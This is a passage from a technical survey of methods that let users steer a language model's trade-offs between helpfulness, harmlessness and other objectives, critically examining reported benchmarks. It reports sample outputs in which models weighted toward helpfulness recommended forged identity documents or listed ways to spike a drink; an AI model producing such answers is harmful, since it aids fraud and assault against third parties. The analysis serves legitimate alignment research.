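The evidence for SteerLM 2.0 is weaker than its derivation. With Llama 3 70B, the MT Bench score rose from 8.17 for the original method to 8.24 after one round and 8.28 after two. Wang and colleagues also used MT Bench to choose which saved version of each model to keep, which makes small gains on it easy to get. On the other three benchmarks, the score stayed level or fell slightly. More importantly, they sampled answers for only one set of attributes (helpfulness, correctness and coherence at 4, complexity and verbosity at 2), because they wanted good answers. They therefore tested general quality, but not whether a model trained this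 way follows a request for verbosity 0 or complexity 4 any better than before, even though poor adherence to requested scores was the problem to be fixed.

### Rewards-in-Context

SteerLM treats attributes as a description of an answer, while Rewards-in-Context, by Yang and colleagues, treats them as competing objectives and is designed to find the best trade-offs between them.

The first stage is SFT on answers labelled with reward-model scores. Each reward model has its own scale, so the method first adjusts the scores to give every objective an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A tag of 1.5 then means 1.5 standard deviations better than the average recorded answer. The tags keep one decimal place, which gives a user finer control than SteerLM's ten levels, and they have no fixed ceiling. Yang and colleagues argue that this helps a model extrapolate to scores higher than any in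 its training data.

The model has to extrapolate, because most answers in HH-RLHF score near the average on both harmlessness and helpfulness, and few come near the Pareto front. The online stage is meant to fill this gap. The developer takes 20,000 requests and, for each one, sets the target score to the maximum on every objective except one, which gets a random value. The model answers the requests, and the reward models score the answers. A filter then removes every answer that falls below the top 30% on all objectives at once. The model trains on the remaining answers, each labelled with the scores it actually got, along with some filtered answers from the original dataset.

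The filter is looser than the phrase "near the Pareto front" suggests, because it keeps any answer in the top 30% on at least one objective, however poor the answer is on the others. With two unrelated objectives, about half of all answers would pass. This may be why the filter mattered little in the ablations. The first stage alone produced a respectable front, and training on new answers from the model itself pushed it outwards. Filtering those answers added only a slight improvement, and mixing in original data made no significant difference, so the new answers seem to be what helps. Even those aren't always necessary, since Yang and colleagues skipped the online stage for half of their main text experiments and judged the results good enough.

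The method failed when two objectives were positively correlated. Yang and colleagues tried two reward models trained on very similar data, whose scores had a correlation of 0.60, and also paired length with reading difficulty, which had a correlation of 0.35. Neither pair gave a clear front. They suggest that the model learned the correlation and followed one score while ignoring the other. The Bayes formula is consistent with this explanation, since a high score on one objective rarely occurs with a low score on the other when the two rise together. Correlated objectives also involve less of a trade-off, so this failure would matter less to a user than a failure on conflicting objectives.

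The extreme settings could produce poor answers, as they did in the hunting example. In one test conversation, a user asked how to get a job as a bank teller under a false identity. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model recommended a fake driver's licence, social security card and birth certificate. At equal weights, it gave ordinary advice about applying for jobs. With all the weight on harmlessness, it asked what a fake identity was. The scores in all of these tests come from the same reward models that supplied the labels, so they don't show how other judges would rate the answers.

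### Turning weights into target scores

A user who expresses preferences as weights, such as 0.8 for harmlessness and 0.2 for helpfulness, still needs to convert them into target scores for the tags. Yang and colleagues found that a linear conversion, which would set the targets 80% of the way up the harmlessness range and 20% of the way up the helpfulness range, works poorly. With equal weights, it sets both targets halfway up their ranges, which is where the average recorded answer scores, so a user who cares equally about both objectives ends up requesting only average scores on both.

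Their alternative starts from a guess about which combinations are possible. Let zᵢ be the requested position in the range of objective i, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The method picks the positions that maximise the weighted sum w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ, subject to a limit on how large they can be together:

(z₁ᵖ + … + zₙᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ 1.

With two objectives and p = 2, the limit is a quarter circle. The best point on it lies in the direction of the weights, so each objective's position is its weight divided by √(w₁² + w₂²). For weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the square root is about 0.825, which gives positions of 0.97 and 0.24.

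As p grows, the quarter circle expands into a square, and at p = ∞ the limit allows the maximum score on every objective at once. That choice would be best whatever the weights, which would make the setting useless. Yang and colleagues therefore add their own rule. An objective whose weight is at least 1/n gets the maximum, and any other gets n times its weight. With two objectives, a weight of 0.8 gives 1.0 and a weight of 0.2 gives 0.4.

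The range itself runs from about −4 to 4 standard deviations, so the tags in the prompt would be:

| Mapping | Positions for (0.8, 0.2) | Tags | Positions for (0.5, 0.5) | Tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.80 and 0.20 | 2.4 and −2.4 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.0 and 0.0 |
| p = 2 | 0.97 and 0.24 | 3.8 and −2.1 | 0.71 and 0.71 | 1.7 and 1.7 |
| p = ∞ | 1.00 and 0.40 | 4.0 and −0.8 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 4.0 and 4.0 |

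In the ablation, p = 2 and p = ∞ gave very similar fronts, and both beat the linear mapping. The similarity is surprising if one takes the tags literally, because at equal weights the two versions put very different scores in the prompt. If scores followed a normal distribution, a score 4 standard deviations above average would occur about once in 30,000 answers, and two such scores together would practically never occur. A model can't learn what such an answer looks like from a dataset of this size. It probably treats very high numbers as "as good as possible", in which case 1.7 and 4.0 could produce similar results.

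The tags in Rewards-in-Context steer the model toward higher or lower scores more than they set exact ones. A user who asks for 4.0 and gets 1.2 has still received a better answer than one who asked for 0. This is enough for tracing a front, which is what Yang and colleagues wanted, but users can't count on getting the score they request. The weights also lose some of their meaning. Under the p = ∞ rule, raising the weight on harmlessness from 0.5 to 0.9 leaves the harmlessness tag at its maximum and only lowers the helpfulness tag.

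Decimal numbers are also an awkward input for a language model, which reads them as pieces of text. *UC-MOA* (2025) cites sensitivity to numbers as a weakness of earlier methods and replaces the numbers with symbolic tokens. Each token stands for a utility function, a formula for how much a user values each combination of scores. The functions can be non-linear, so one could express a preference that plain weights cannot, such as wanting safety up to a certain level and not caring beyond it. The drawback is that users choose from a library of preferences instead of setting their own numbers.

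### Controllable Preference Optimization

*Controllable Preference Optimization* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2024) introduced CPO, which combines target scores with DPO. Its three objectives are helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The user sets a target by putting a tag such as Helpfulness:5, in angle brackets, before the request. The user can tag one, two or all three objectives, and the model should do as well as it can on any without a tag.

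Training begins with SFT on labelled answers, as in SteerLM. The next stage needs pairs of answers in which one is better, and which one is better depends on the tag. Each answer gets a total

R = ω₁g₁ + … + ωₙgₙ,

where ωᵢ is the weight of objective i. If the objective has no tag, gᵢ is the answer's rating pᵢ. If it has a tag with target cᵢ, then gᵢ = −λᵢ · |pᵢ − cᵢ|, a penalty that grows with the distance from the target in either direction. λᵢ sets how much a miss costs.

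Two answers can have the same honesty and harmlessness ratings while one is rated 5 for helpfulness and the other 3. Without a tag, the first has the higher total, so DPO makes it more likely. With the tag Helpfulness:3, the second matches the target and the first is two points off, so DPO makes the second more likely instead. The model therefore sees an example of a wrong answer for a given setting, which plain SFT on labels doesn't provide.

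Guo and colleagues tested this on Mistral 7B by asking for each level of helpfulness in turn and scoring the answers on MT Bench. They compared CPO with its SFT stage alone and with the SFT stage followed by ordinary DPO.

| Requested helpfulness | SFT stage only | SFT stage, then ordinary DPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.48 | 6.46 | 1.29 |
| 2 | 5.55 | 6.53 | 2.12 |
| 3 | 6.11 | 6.51 | 5.33 |
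| 4 | 6.50 | 6.81 | 6.87 |
| 5 | 6.63 | 6.83 | 6.92 |

Ordinary DPO removed most of the control that SFT had taught. The score gap between the lowest and highest requests shrank from 2.15 points to 0.37, because DPO pushed the model towards good answers regardless of the tag. CPO widened the gap to 5.63. This is the clearest evidence among these methods that training has to penalize missed targets for the tags to keep working.

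The control is still far from even. Raising the requested level from 2 to 3 adds more than three points, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds 0.05. For honesty, a request for 3 gave a lower score than a request for 2. Most of the extra range is at the bottom, where CPO has learned to write very unhelpful answers on demand, which few users want. At levels 4 and 5, where most people would set the tag, CPO is within a tenth of a point of the model with ordinary DPO. Guo and colleagues also found that as λ rose, the answers followed the tags more closely, but their quality improved only at first and then declined.

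### The average of 7.69

Guo and colleagues present CPO as a way to ease the conflict between objectives. Their main evidence is its average score of 7.69 out of 10 across helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, all graded by GPT-4. They measured helpfulness on MT Bench, honesty on HaluEval 2.0, which tests for made-up facts, and harmlessness on 200 jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safety training. With the same training data, ordinary DPO averaged 6.38, and Curry-DPO, a version that trains on the objectives in successive rounds, averaged 6.71.

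But the 7.69 combines results from three settings, with the tag Helpfulness:5 for the helpfulness test, Honesty:5 for the honesty test and Harmlessness:5 for the jailbreaks. The paper also reports results with the same tag throughout.

| Model and tag | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 5.99 | 8.02 | 5.14 | 6.38 |
| Curry-DPO | 6.90 | 8.22 | 5.02 | 6.71 |
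| CPO, Helpfulness:5 | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 | 6.26 |
| CPO, Honesty:5 | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 | 6.71 |
| CPO, Harmlessness:5 | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 | 5.92 |
| CPO, best tag for each test | 7.11 | 8.66 | 7.30 | 7.69 |

With a single tag, CPO's best average equals Curry-DPO's, and two of its three settings score below ordinary DPO. The objectives still conflict, with helpfulness dropping to 4.09 under Harmlessness:5 and harmlessness dropping to 3.37 under Helpfulness:5. CPO lets someone choose which objective to favor for each request, but its score of 7.69 depends on that choice always being correct.

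Other models can also benefit from knowing in advance what kind of request is coming. Guo and colleagues tested several public models trained by other groups. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 7.56 for helpfulness and 8.86 for honesty, and LLaMA2-7B-chat scored 6.55 for harmlessness. Sending the jailbreak prompts to LLaMA and everything else to Mistral would average 7.66, almost the same as CPO. This shows how much of CPO's average comes from that advance knowledge, though it doesn't show that CPO is a poor method, because the models had different training data. CPO does usefully allow the switch within a single model, but a developer would still need a way to choose the right scores for each request, which is a hard problem.

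A fairer test of the claim would keep all three tags fixed at 5. Guo and colleagues show this for one request, about hiding money from law enforcement. With helpfulness and honesty at 5, the model listed offshore accounts, shell companies and cryptocurrencies. When they added Harmlessness:5, it said that hiding money from the police was illegal and suggested retirement accounts, tax planning and charitable giving instead. This is a good answer and suggests that the tags can work together. However, the paper gives no benchmark scores for that setting, so we can't compare its average with 6.38 and 6.71.

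## How does a model learn to follow relative weights?

A user can request target scores that no answer could earn. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with helpfulness 10 and verbosity 1, which may be impossible because a few words can't cover the play. Weights avoid this problem because, for any set of weights, some answer has the highest weighted total.

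Weights need a different kind of training, however, because a recorded answer has scores that a developer can write into the prompt, but no weights. The same answer can be right for a user who cares mostly about helpfulness and wrong for one who cares mostly about harmlessness. The methods in this family therefore have the model write answers during training and evaluate each answer using the weights in its prompt.

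### One objective for every set of weights

Let w stand for the weights in the prompt, and w · r(x, y) for the weighted total w₁r₁(x, y) + … + wₙrₙ(x, y). Training draws requests and weights at random and tries to maximise

average of w · r(x, y) − β · KL(π(· | x, w) ‖ π_ref).

The average is over the weights, the requests and the model's answers. This is the RLHF formula, except that the weights vary between examples and the policy receives them as input.

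For any fixed w, the best policy is the one that MORLHF would look for at those weights:

π*(y | x, w) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(w · r(x, y) / β).

Here, one model has to approximate the formula for every w at once.

Suppose a request has two possible answers, A and B. A scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, while B scores 0.4 and 0.8. If the starting model produces them equally often and β is 0.1, the ideal policy changes with the weights as follows.

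| Weights (helpfulness, harmlessness) | A's total | B's total | Ideal share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.78 | 0.48 | 95% |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.66 | 0.56 | 73% |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 50% |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 0.42 | 0.72 | 5% |

The same numbers show why a model would learn to use the weights in its prompt. Suppose half the training prompts carry the weights (0.8, 0.2) and half carry (0.2, 0.8). A model that always writes A earns 0.60 on average, and so does one that always writes B. A model that writes A for the first kind of prompt and B for the second earns 0.75.

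A model takes time to learn to follow the weights, and until it does, the KL penalty restrains it more than it would a specialist. A model that ignores the weights responds to each objective in proportion to that objective's average weight, which is a half when there are two objectives. The same β then restrains it twice as strongly as it would a model trained on one objective. Lee and colleagues divided β by the number of objectives in some runs and got better fronts, which suggests that their models had only partly learned to use the weights. They also raised a second limit on drift in those runs, so the smaller β may not explain the whole gain.

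### From switches to numbers

In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) used the simplest possible weights, 0 and 1. They wrote a pair of sentences stating opposite preferences for each of three qualities: expertise (suitable for a schoolchild or for a PhD student), informativeness (concise or complete) and style (friendly or unfriendly). Each prompt included one sentence from each pair, which gives eight combinations. During reinforcement learning, a reward model scored every answer three times, once for each of the three sentences in the prompt, and the average was the reward. They called this prompted multi-objective reinforcement learning (P-MORL) and used it as a baseline for a method that merges models.

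Twenty-four crowdworkers compared answers to 50 requests under all eight combinations. The baseline, P-MORL, won 58.7% of decided comparisons on average against five other methods. The merging method won 55.3%, and plain prompting, which gives the starting model the same preference sentences without further training, won 44.7%. With GPT-4 as judge, merging won 55.2%, P-MORL 52.5% and plain prompting 51.7%. Jang and colleagues used the same 50 requests to choose which saved version of each trained policy to evaluate, which favours the trained methods over plain prompting. The human ratings are still reasonable evidence that reinforcement learning taught the model something that prompting alone did not.

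Switches can't express that brevity matters twice as much as friendliness. Wang and colleagues' method, Directional Preference Alignment, replaces them with a direction, which is a list of numbers whose squares add up to 1. Unlike preference weights, these numbers can be negative. The direction (0.8, 0.6) rewards both helpfulness and verbosity, while (0.8, −0.6) rewards helpfulness and penalises verbosity. Suppose a long answer scores 70 for helpfulness and 80 for verbosity, and a short one scores 60 and 40. In the first direction, the long answer has the higher weighted total, 104 compared with 72. In the second, the short answer does, with 24 compared with 8.

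The training method is *rejection sampling*. The model writes several answers to a request with a random direction in its prompt, a reward model scores them, and the developer keeps only the answer with the highest total score. The developer fine-tunes the model on many answers selected this way, then repeats the process with the new model. Wang and colleagues applied this method to Mistral 7B and report that users could trade helpfulness against verbosity while quality stayed competitive with DPO.

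Rejection sampling fixes the main flaw of SteerLM's original training, in which an answer that missed its target became a correct example of some other target. With rejection sampling, the weights in the prompt determine which answer the model imitates. But the method discards the losing answers, so the model never learns what to avoid under given weights.

### Learning from pairs

MO-ODPO (multi-objective online DPO), by Gupta and colleagues, also trains on the losing answers. "Online" means that the model writes new answers throughout training. Each step goes as follows.

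1. Draw a set of weights at random and round them to one decimal place.
2. Write them in front of the request, for example "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2".
3. Have the current model write two answers to this prompt.
4. Score both answers with every reward model. The reward models see the original request without the weights.
5. Add up each answer's scores using the weights, and label the answer with the higher total as preferred.
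6. Apply the DPO loss to the pair, with the weights still in the prompt.

Suppose the model writes answers A and B from the table above. With the weights (0.8, 0.2), A wins by 0.78 to 0.48, so the model learns to favour A after that prefix. With (0.2, 0.8), B wins by 0.72 to 0.42, so the model learns to favour B. The answers and their scores are the same in both cases, so the prefix is the only part of the input that could explain why the label flipped.

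If one answer in a pair scores higher on both objectives, it wins at any weights, so the model can learn from that pair to write better answers but not to follow the prompt. The scales of the rewards also matter. If answer A leads by a on helpfulness and answer B leads by b on harmlessness, A wins whenever the weight on helpfulness is above b / (a + b). With leads of 0.5 each, the label flips at a weight of 0.5. If the harmlessness model used a scale ten times smaller, B's lead would be 0.05, and A would be labelled better at any weight above about 0.09, which is almost every setting. Gupta and colleagues avoid this by rescaling every reward to run from roughly 0 to 1.

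Lee and colleagues point out that the loss also ignores the size of the gap between totals. A pair with totals of 0.78 and 0.48 has the same effect as a pair with 0.61 and 0.60, although the second pair's label could easily be noise. Reinforcement learning avoids this weakness because it uses the scores themselves.

### How well MO-ODPO works

Gupta and colleagues trained two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 on two tasks. One was answering requests from HH-RLHF, with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. The other was summarising Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, with one reward for the summary's quality and another for whether the post supports the summary. They gave MO-ODPO and the methods they compared it with similar amounts of computation, and ran each model at 11 sets of weights.

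On both tasks and at both sizes, MO-ODPO's front was better than those of Rewards-in-Context, Rewarded Soups and a version of P-MORL with numerical weights. The only competing method it didn't dominate was a merging method that also used online DPO. Its front was also comparable to the results of separate online DPO models, each trained at one of five sets of weights. Together, those models took two and a half times as much computation as MO-ODPO.

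The reward models that produced these fronts also provided the training signal, so the researchers used another language model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, to compare 1,000 responses. MO-ODPO won on a prompt only if its answer was better on one quality and at least as good on the other, and if the verdict stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped. Its win rate was 3% to 15% higher than those of the other methods, with the smallest lead over P-MORL.

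Answer length accounts for some of MO-ODPO's lead. Gupta and colleagues tested a penalty of 0.002 points per token, which came to about a quarter of the reward scale for the longest answers. MO-ODPO stayed ahead, but the fronts moved much closer together. Each result also comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

With MO-ODPO, the model learned to write better answers before it learned to follow the weights. After one pass through the Reddit posts, it already scored higher than Rewards-in-Context, but its results were similar across different weights. Further passes made them differ more. Rewards-in-Context's results varied with the weights early in training but then did not improve. A developer who stops MO-ODPO training when the average reward looks good could therefore end up with a strong model that barely responds to the weights.

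In one sample prompt, the models were asked how to get a job as a bank teller with a fake identity, with a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness. The MO-ODPO model advised against it and listed the risks, while the P-MORL model suggested a fake CV with made-up skills. But when asked how to spike someone's drink, at the same weights, the MO-ODPO model listed ways to do it and then called it dangerous and potentially criminal. A weighted sum encourages this kind of answer because a warning can earn back some of the harmlessness points that the rest of the answer lost.

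Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the spread. They trained MO-ODPO with LoRA on Llama 2 7B, tried several learning rates, values of β and ways of drawing weights, and got nearly the same results at every setting, even after four passes through the data. They suggest that the outcome depends mainly on how steerable the starting model already is, because when a model writes two similar answers, there is little difference between them to label. Gupta and colleagues trained all of their model's parameters, and for longer. Their model was smaller but still produced a well-spread front, so size alone probably doesn't explain the failure.

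### Which weights should training draw?

All of these methods draw weights at random, and the way they draw them turns out to matter a great deal. The usual choice is a *Dirichlet distribution*, which produces sets of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. It has one parameter per objective, here called α. If every α is 1, all sets of weights are equally likely. Smaller values favour the extremes, where one objective has nearly all the weight, and larger values favour even splits. For two objectives:

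| α | Each weight between 0.25 and 0.75 | One weight above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% of draws | 41% of draws |
| 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 5 | 90% | 0.2% |

Gupta and colleagues tried five values from 0.3 to 1.5. On HH-RLHF, small values produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but couldn't balance the two, and 1.0 worked best. On Reddit summaries, large values produced a model that gave much the same result at every setting, and 0.7 worked best. *Conditioned Language Policy*, which also puts the weights into a model's parameters, reports a similar sensitivity for models that get the weights only from the prompt.

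Lee and colleagues found an even sharper conflict within one dataset, HH-RLHF, when they trained models with α fixed at 0.5, 1 and 5. Of the three values, 5 was the best for harmlessness against helpfulness but the worst for humour against helpfulness, where the front collapsed at 5 and was restored at 0.5. The harmlessness result fits what Gupta and colleagues saw on the same data with a different model and training method, so it probably reflects the objectives more than the training details.

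One problem is that training maximises an average. Suppose a change to the model would raise the weighted total by 0.1 for 90% of the weights drawn and lower it by 0.1 for the other 10%. The average goes up by 0.08, so training makes the change, and users whose weights are in that 10% get worse answers. A developer could draw those weights more often, but can't tell in advance which weights will need it, and these may change as the model improves.

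### An adversary that picks the weights

In MAESTRO, the method of Lee and colleagues, the prompt begins with a sentence such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a short description of each objective. The policy learns by ordinary reinforcement learning on the weighted total of the rewards. During training, a second procedure, called the adversary, keeps shifting the Dirichlet distribution towards weights where the policy currently does badly.

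Each round has two parts. First, the adversary draws eight requests with weights, and the policy answers them. The adversary converts each score into roughly the share of the batch that it beats, so that an objective with large numbers doesn't dominate, and adds these up using the weights to get a result R for each answer. It then updates each parameter by

αᵢ ← αᵢ · exp(−η · gᵢ),

where η is a step size, usually 0.1, and gᵢ is the average of

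(R − average R) · (log wᵢ − expected log wᵢ).

If answers do worse than average when objective i has a high weight, gᵢ is negative and αᵢ goes up, so later draws give that objective more weight. In the second part, the policy trains on 64 requests with weights from the updated distribution.

Suppose both parameters are 1, so the expected value of log wᵢ is −1. Four of the eight answers have equal weights and a result of 0.4. The other four have a result of 0.6 and weights of 0.95 and 0.05, with each objective getting the larger weight twice. Then g is about −0.04 for both objectives, and both parameters rise by 0.4%. This makes even splits slightly more common. One pass through a dataset of 30,000 prompts includes about 470 such steps, so a persistent weakness can reshape the distribution.

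Lee and colleagues don't let the adversary pick the single worst set of weights each time, because training would then improve the model at only that set and jump to another whenever it became the worst. Capping the parameters at 100 keeps the adversary's draws spread over a range of nearby weights.

But a low total doesn't always mean that the model has more to learn. When helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, an answer at equal weights has to compromise on both, so it gets a lower total than a purely helpful answer gets when only helpfulness counts. In these experiments, the totals were far lower in the middle than at the ends, and the adversary concentrated there. Some of the training may therefore go to weights where the policy is already close to the best possible result. To check this, a developer would have to know the best achievable total at each set of weights, which would take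 the separate training runs that the method is meant to replace.

### What the adversary adds

Lee and colleagues tested MAESTRO on HH-RLHF, BeaverTails (a dataset whose prompts are mostly harmful) and Reddit summaries. They compared it with Rewarded Soups, Rewards-in-Context and two newer methods, Bone Soups and Panacea. Bone Soups merges models that were each trained on a mixture of objectives. Panacea trains one model on random weights, but feeds them into its adapter instead of its prompt. The table gives average hypervolumes over five runs, and these averages are comparable within each column.

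| Method | BeaverTails, harmless–helpful | BeaverTails, humour–helpful | Reddit, quality–faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.92 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 6.98 | 1.47 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 4.55 | 1.32 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.79 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 8.87 | 1.48 |

MAESTRO clearly leads on both pairs of objectives in BeaverTails. On the plots, it has the outermost front for both pairs in HH-RLHF, and it matches or beats MORLHF while taking about as much training as a single MORLHF model. With three objectives on BeaverTails, it covers a wider region than the merging methods or Rewards-in-Context.

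The adversary is meant to raise the weighted total at the set of weights where the model does worst, so that total is a more direct test of it. On this measure, MAESTRO scored 0.76 on BeaverTails for harmlessness and helpfulness, against 0.41 for the next best method, and 1.08 for humour and helpfulness, against 0.67.

On the summaries, however, MAESTRO's lead over Bone Soups in hypervolume is far smaller than the variation between runs, and its worst-served total ranks fourth of the five methods. Lee and colleagues attribute this to how little the objectives conflict, which limits what a weight can change. The two reward models ranked pairs of summaries in the same order 44% of the time, close to the 50% expected from unrelated scorers, so a model can often improve one score without lowering the other. With a different reward model for quality, MAESTRO gave nearly identical answers at every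 setting, and even separately trained MORLHF models differed only slightly.

The comparison with fixed distributions isolates the adversary's effect. For harmlessness and helpfulness on HH-RLHF, MAESTRO's front is about as wide as the front with α = 5, and the results along it are somewhat better. For humour and helpfulness, MAESTRO covers trade-offs that none of the three fixed values of α reached. A developer could try several fixed values and keep the best, as Gupta and colleagues did, but that requires a training run for each value and may still miss part of the front.

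Other parts of the design matter less. Replacing the ranks in the adversary's update with rescaled scores barely changed the results. Removing the descriptions of the objectives from the prompt narrowed the fronts, mostly for humour. The humour score comes from a classifier that gives higher scores to short, casual replies, so the prompt defines humour as being brief and casual, with quick clarifying questions or playful asides. A user who asks for 80% humour is therefore putting that weight on the style the classifier rewards.

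### Making the scores match the weights

"Be 60% A and 40% B" can describe how much each counts toward a score or how much of each to produce. He et al. illustrate the difference with a game in which a fisherman spends each step either fishing or gathering wood. Each attempt succeeds half the time, so over 200 steps he can collect any mix of about 100 items. With weights of 0.6 on wood and 0.4 on fish, 100 pieces of wood are worth 60 points, while 60 pieces of wood and 40 fish are worth 52. The best plan is therefore to gather only wood, as it is for any weight on wood above 0.5.

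This makes sense if the weights are how much each item is worth, but not if the user wanted a 60:40 mix. When He and colleagues trained a separate policy on the weighted sum for each of nine settings, one item often dominated. They want a model whose results are proportional to the weights.

Their method, Multi-Objective Control (MOC), therefore gives the policy two goals. One is the weighted total. The other is a penalty that grows as the average rewards move away from the numbers in the prompt, once the mean squared difference exceeds 0.1. For this to make sense the rewards need a similar scale to the weights, so the method converts each reward to

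(r − mean) / (2 · standard deviation) + 1.

At each step, the method uses a result from optimisation theory to set how much each goal counts. Each goal has a gradient, the direction in which changing the parameters improves it fastest. The shortest weighted average of the two gradients is a direction that improves both goals, unless no such direction exists. Full gradients for both goals would take a lot of computation in a large model, so He and colleagues replace them with an estimate from quantities that reinforcement learning already computes. This brings the total computation close to that of ordinary RLHF. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a single graphics processor.

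The penalty makes each weight act more like a target score for its reward. An average answer has a converted reward of 1, but no weight can exceed 1. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the penalty alone favours answers that are 0.4 standard deviations below average on one objective and 1.6 below on the other, so the weighted total has to pull the rewards back up.

The combination worked better than either part. He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on harmlessness and helpfulness with both goals, then with each one alone. They tested 11 sets of weights and counted how many of the 55 possible pairs of settings gave results in the right order, reporting this as a correlation called Kendall's tau. Converted back to counts, the results are:

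| Training goal | Hypervolume | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 10.9 | 54 of 55 |
| Weighted total only | 6.3 | 43 of 55 |
| Penalty only | 1.9 | 28 of 55 |

He and colleagues conclude that the weighted total provides quality and the penalty provides control. The last row doesn't fully fit this conclusion, since the penalty alone gave no more control than chance. The middle row doesn't show that weighted totals steer badly in general. MAESTRO trains only on weighted totals and produced wide, well-ordered fronts, although it used another base model and chose its weights differently. Lee and colleagues did not include MOC among their baselines, so it's unclear which method is better.

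In the main tests, on Llama 2 7B, MOC's hypervolume was 14.2 for humour and helpfulness, while no rival exceeded 6.8. For harmlessness and helpfulness the lead was much smaller, at 10.2 against 9.3 for Rewards-in-Context. The separately trained MORLHF models reached 9.0, but they covered five sets of weights instead of 11, which tends to lower the hypervolume. MOC and MORLHF both put every pair of settings in the right order, and Rewarded Soups came close, so MOC's advantage in control is mainly over Rewards-in-Context.

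MOC still followed weights it hadn't seen in training. This is modest generalisation, because the training weights ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, so any new weight lies between two of them. Adding a third objective was harder. With harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, the average correlation between a weight and the reward it should raise was 0.66, compared with 0.33 for Rewards-in-Context.

One example shows that the right order of scores doesn't guarantee a sensible answer. Asked how to get close to a crocodile, the model suggested moving slowly and distracting the animal with food when all the weight was on helpfulness. With all the weight on humour, it recommended a really big hat. With equal weights, it suggested enchantments, leather armour and a helmet, which isn't useful advice and isn't obviously funnier than the answer with all the weight on humour.

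### What a weighted sum can't select

Weighted totals also have a limit that better training can't remove. Imagine a request with three possible answers, scored on helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Answer | Scores | Total with weight w on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Full instructions, no warnings | (1, 0) | w |
| A refusal | (0, 1) | 1 − w |
| Partial help with some cautions | (0.45, 0.45) | 0.45 |

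No other answer beats the third on both objectives, so it belongs to the Pareto front of single answers. But either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so one of the first two answers always has a higher total, and no weights select the third. If the third answer scored 0.55 on both objectives instead, it would win for any w between 0.45 and 0.55. On a plot, the third answer can win only if its point lies above the straight line between the first two.

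One could reply that the compromise isn't worth having, because a policy that flips a coin between the first two answers averages 0.5 on each objective, while the compromise scores 0.45 on both. In general, if policies can randomise freely, the front of average scores never bends inwards, and Lee and colleagues note that weighted sums then miss essentially nothing.

Each user receives a single answer, though, not an average. If a model alternates between extremes, someone who asks how to take a strong painkiller gets either instructions without warnings or a refusal, and would probably prefer a compromise. The fronts throughout this research plot average scores, so they can't distinguish such a model from one that writes balanced answers. MOC's penalty doesn't solve this either, because, as defined, it compares the weights with average rewards, and a model that picks each extreme half the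 time has perfectly balanced averages.

The KL penalty makes this limit less strict. If the starting model writes all three answers equally often and the weights are equal, the ideal policy writes the compromise 23% of the time when β is 0.1. When β is 0.01, the value Gupta and colleagues used, the share drops to about 0.3%.

How often real answers fall into this gap is unknown. At equal weights, MAESTRO's reply about hunting listed animals and then mentioned licences and local laws, which shows that a weighted sum can select a balanced answer if that answer scores high enough. If it doesn't, the developer needs a different way to combine the scores. For example, if each answer's reward were the lower of its two scores, the three answers would get 0, 0 and 0.45, and the compromise would win.

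## Can the preference be stated in ordinary words?

A user can ask in one sentence for partial help with a few cautions, a response that a weighted sum may never select. Settings in ordinary words are the most flexible of the three kinds but also the least precise, and people need no training to write them.

### What words gain and what they lose

A tag covers only an objective that the developer chose before training, but a written description can state a new one because it uses words the model already knows. It can also include conditions and exceptions. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) quotes the rules of a game company that permits graphic fights, blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs. With tags, the company would need a separate objective for each kind of gore.

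Words can also express differences that a score doesn't capture. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, point out that a correct but redundant answer and a compact one full of typos might both score 0.8. Someone who asks the model for a 0.8 answer could therefore get either.

A drawback of using words is that they have no reliable order. A weight of 0.7 lies between 0.6 and 0.8, but it is unclear whether "fairly cautious" is stricter than "reasonably careful". Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, ran into this problem when they needed the same safety rule at several levels of strictness. They ranked the subtypes of each harm by severity, then had a language model write one version of the rule that banned only the worst subtype, another that banned the worst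 two, and so on. The share of unsafe conversations that a classifier caught did not change steadily from one version to the next, partly because the rewritten rules didn't always ban what they were meant to. Jiang and colleagues therefore kept only the pairs of rules that passed a statistical test of their order. When they checked 100 of these pairs by hand, 85% matched the intended order.

Their finished reward model, which scores answers against written rules, was also very sensitive to how a permission was phrased. When the rules banned a category of harm, the model marked 84.3% of the conversations containing that harm as unsafe. Deleting the category from the rules lowered the figure only to about 72%, while replacing the ban with explicit permission lowered it to about 14%. A user who wants a model to discuss something is therefore better off saying so, since leaving out the prohibition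 may change little. The test used a model that judges answers, but a model that writes them also has to handle topics its instructions don't mention.

### The same labels as words and as numbers

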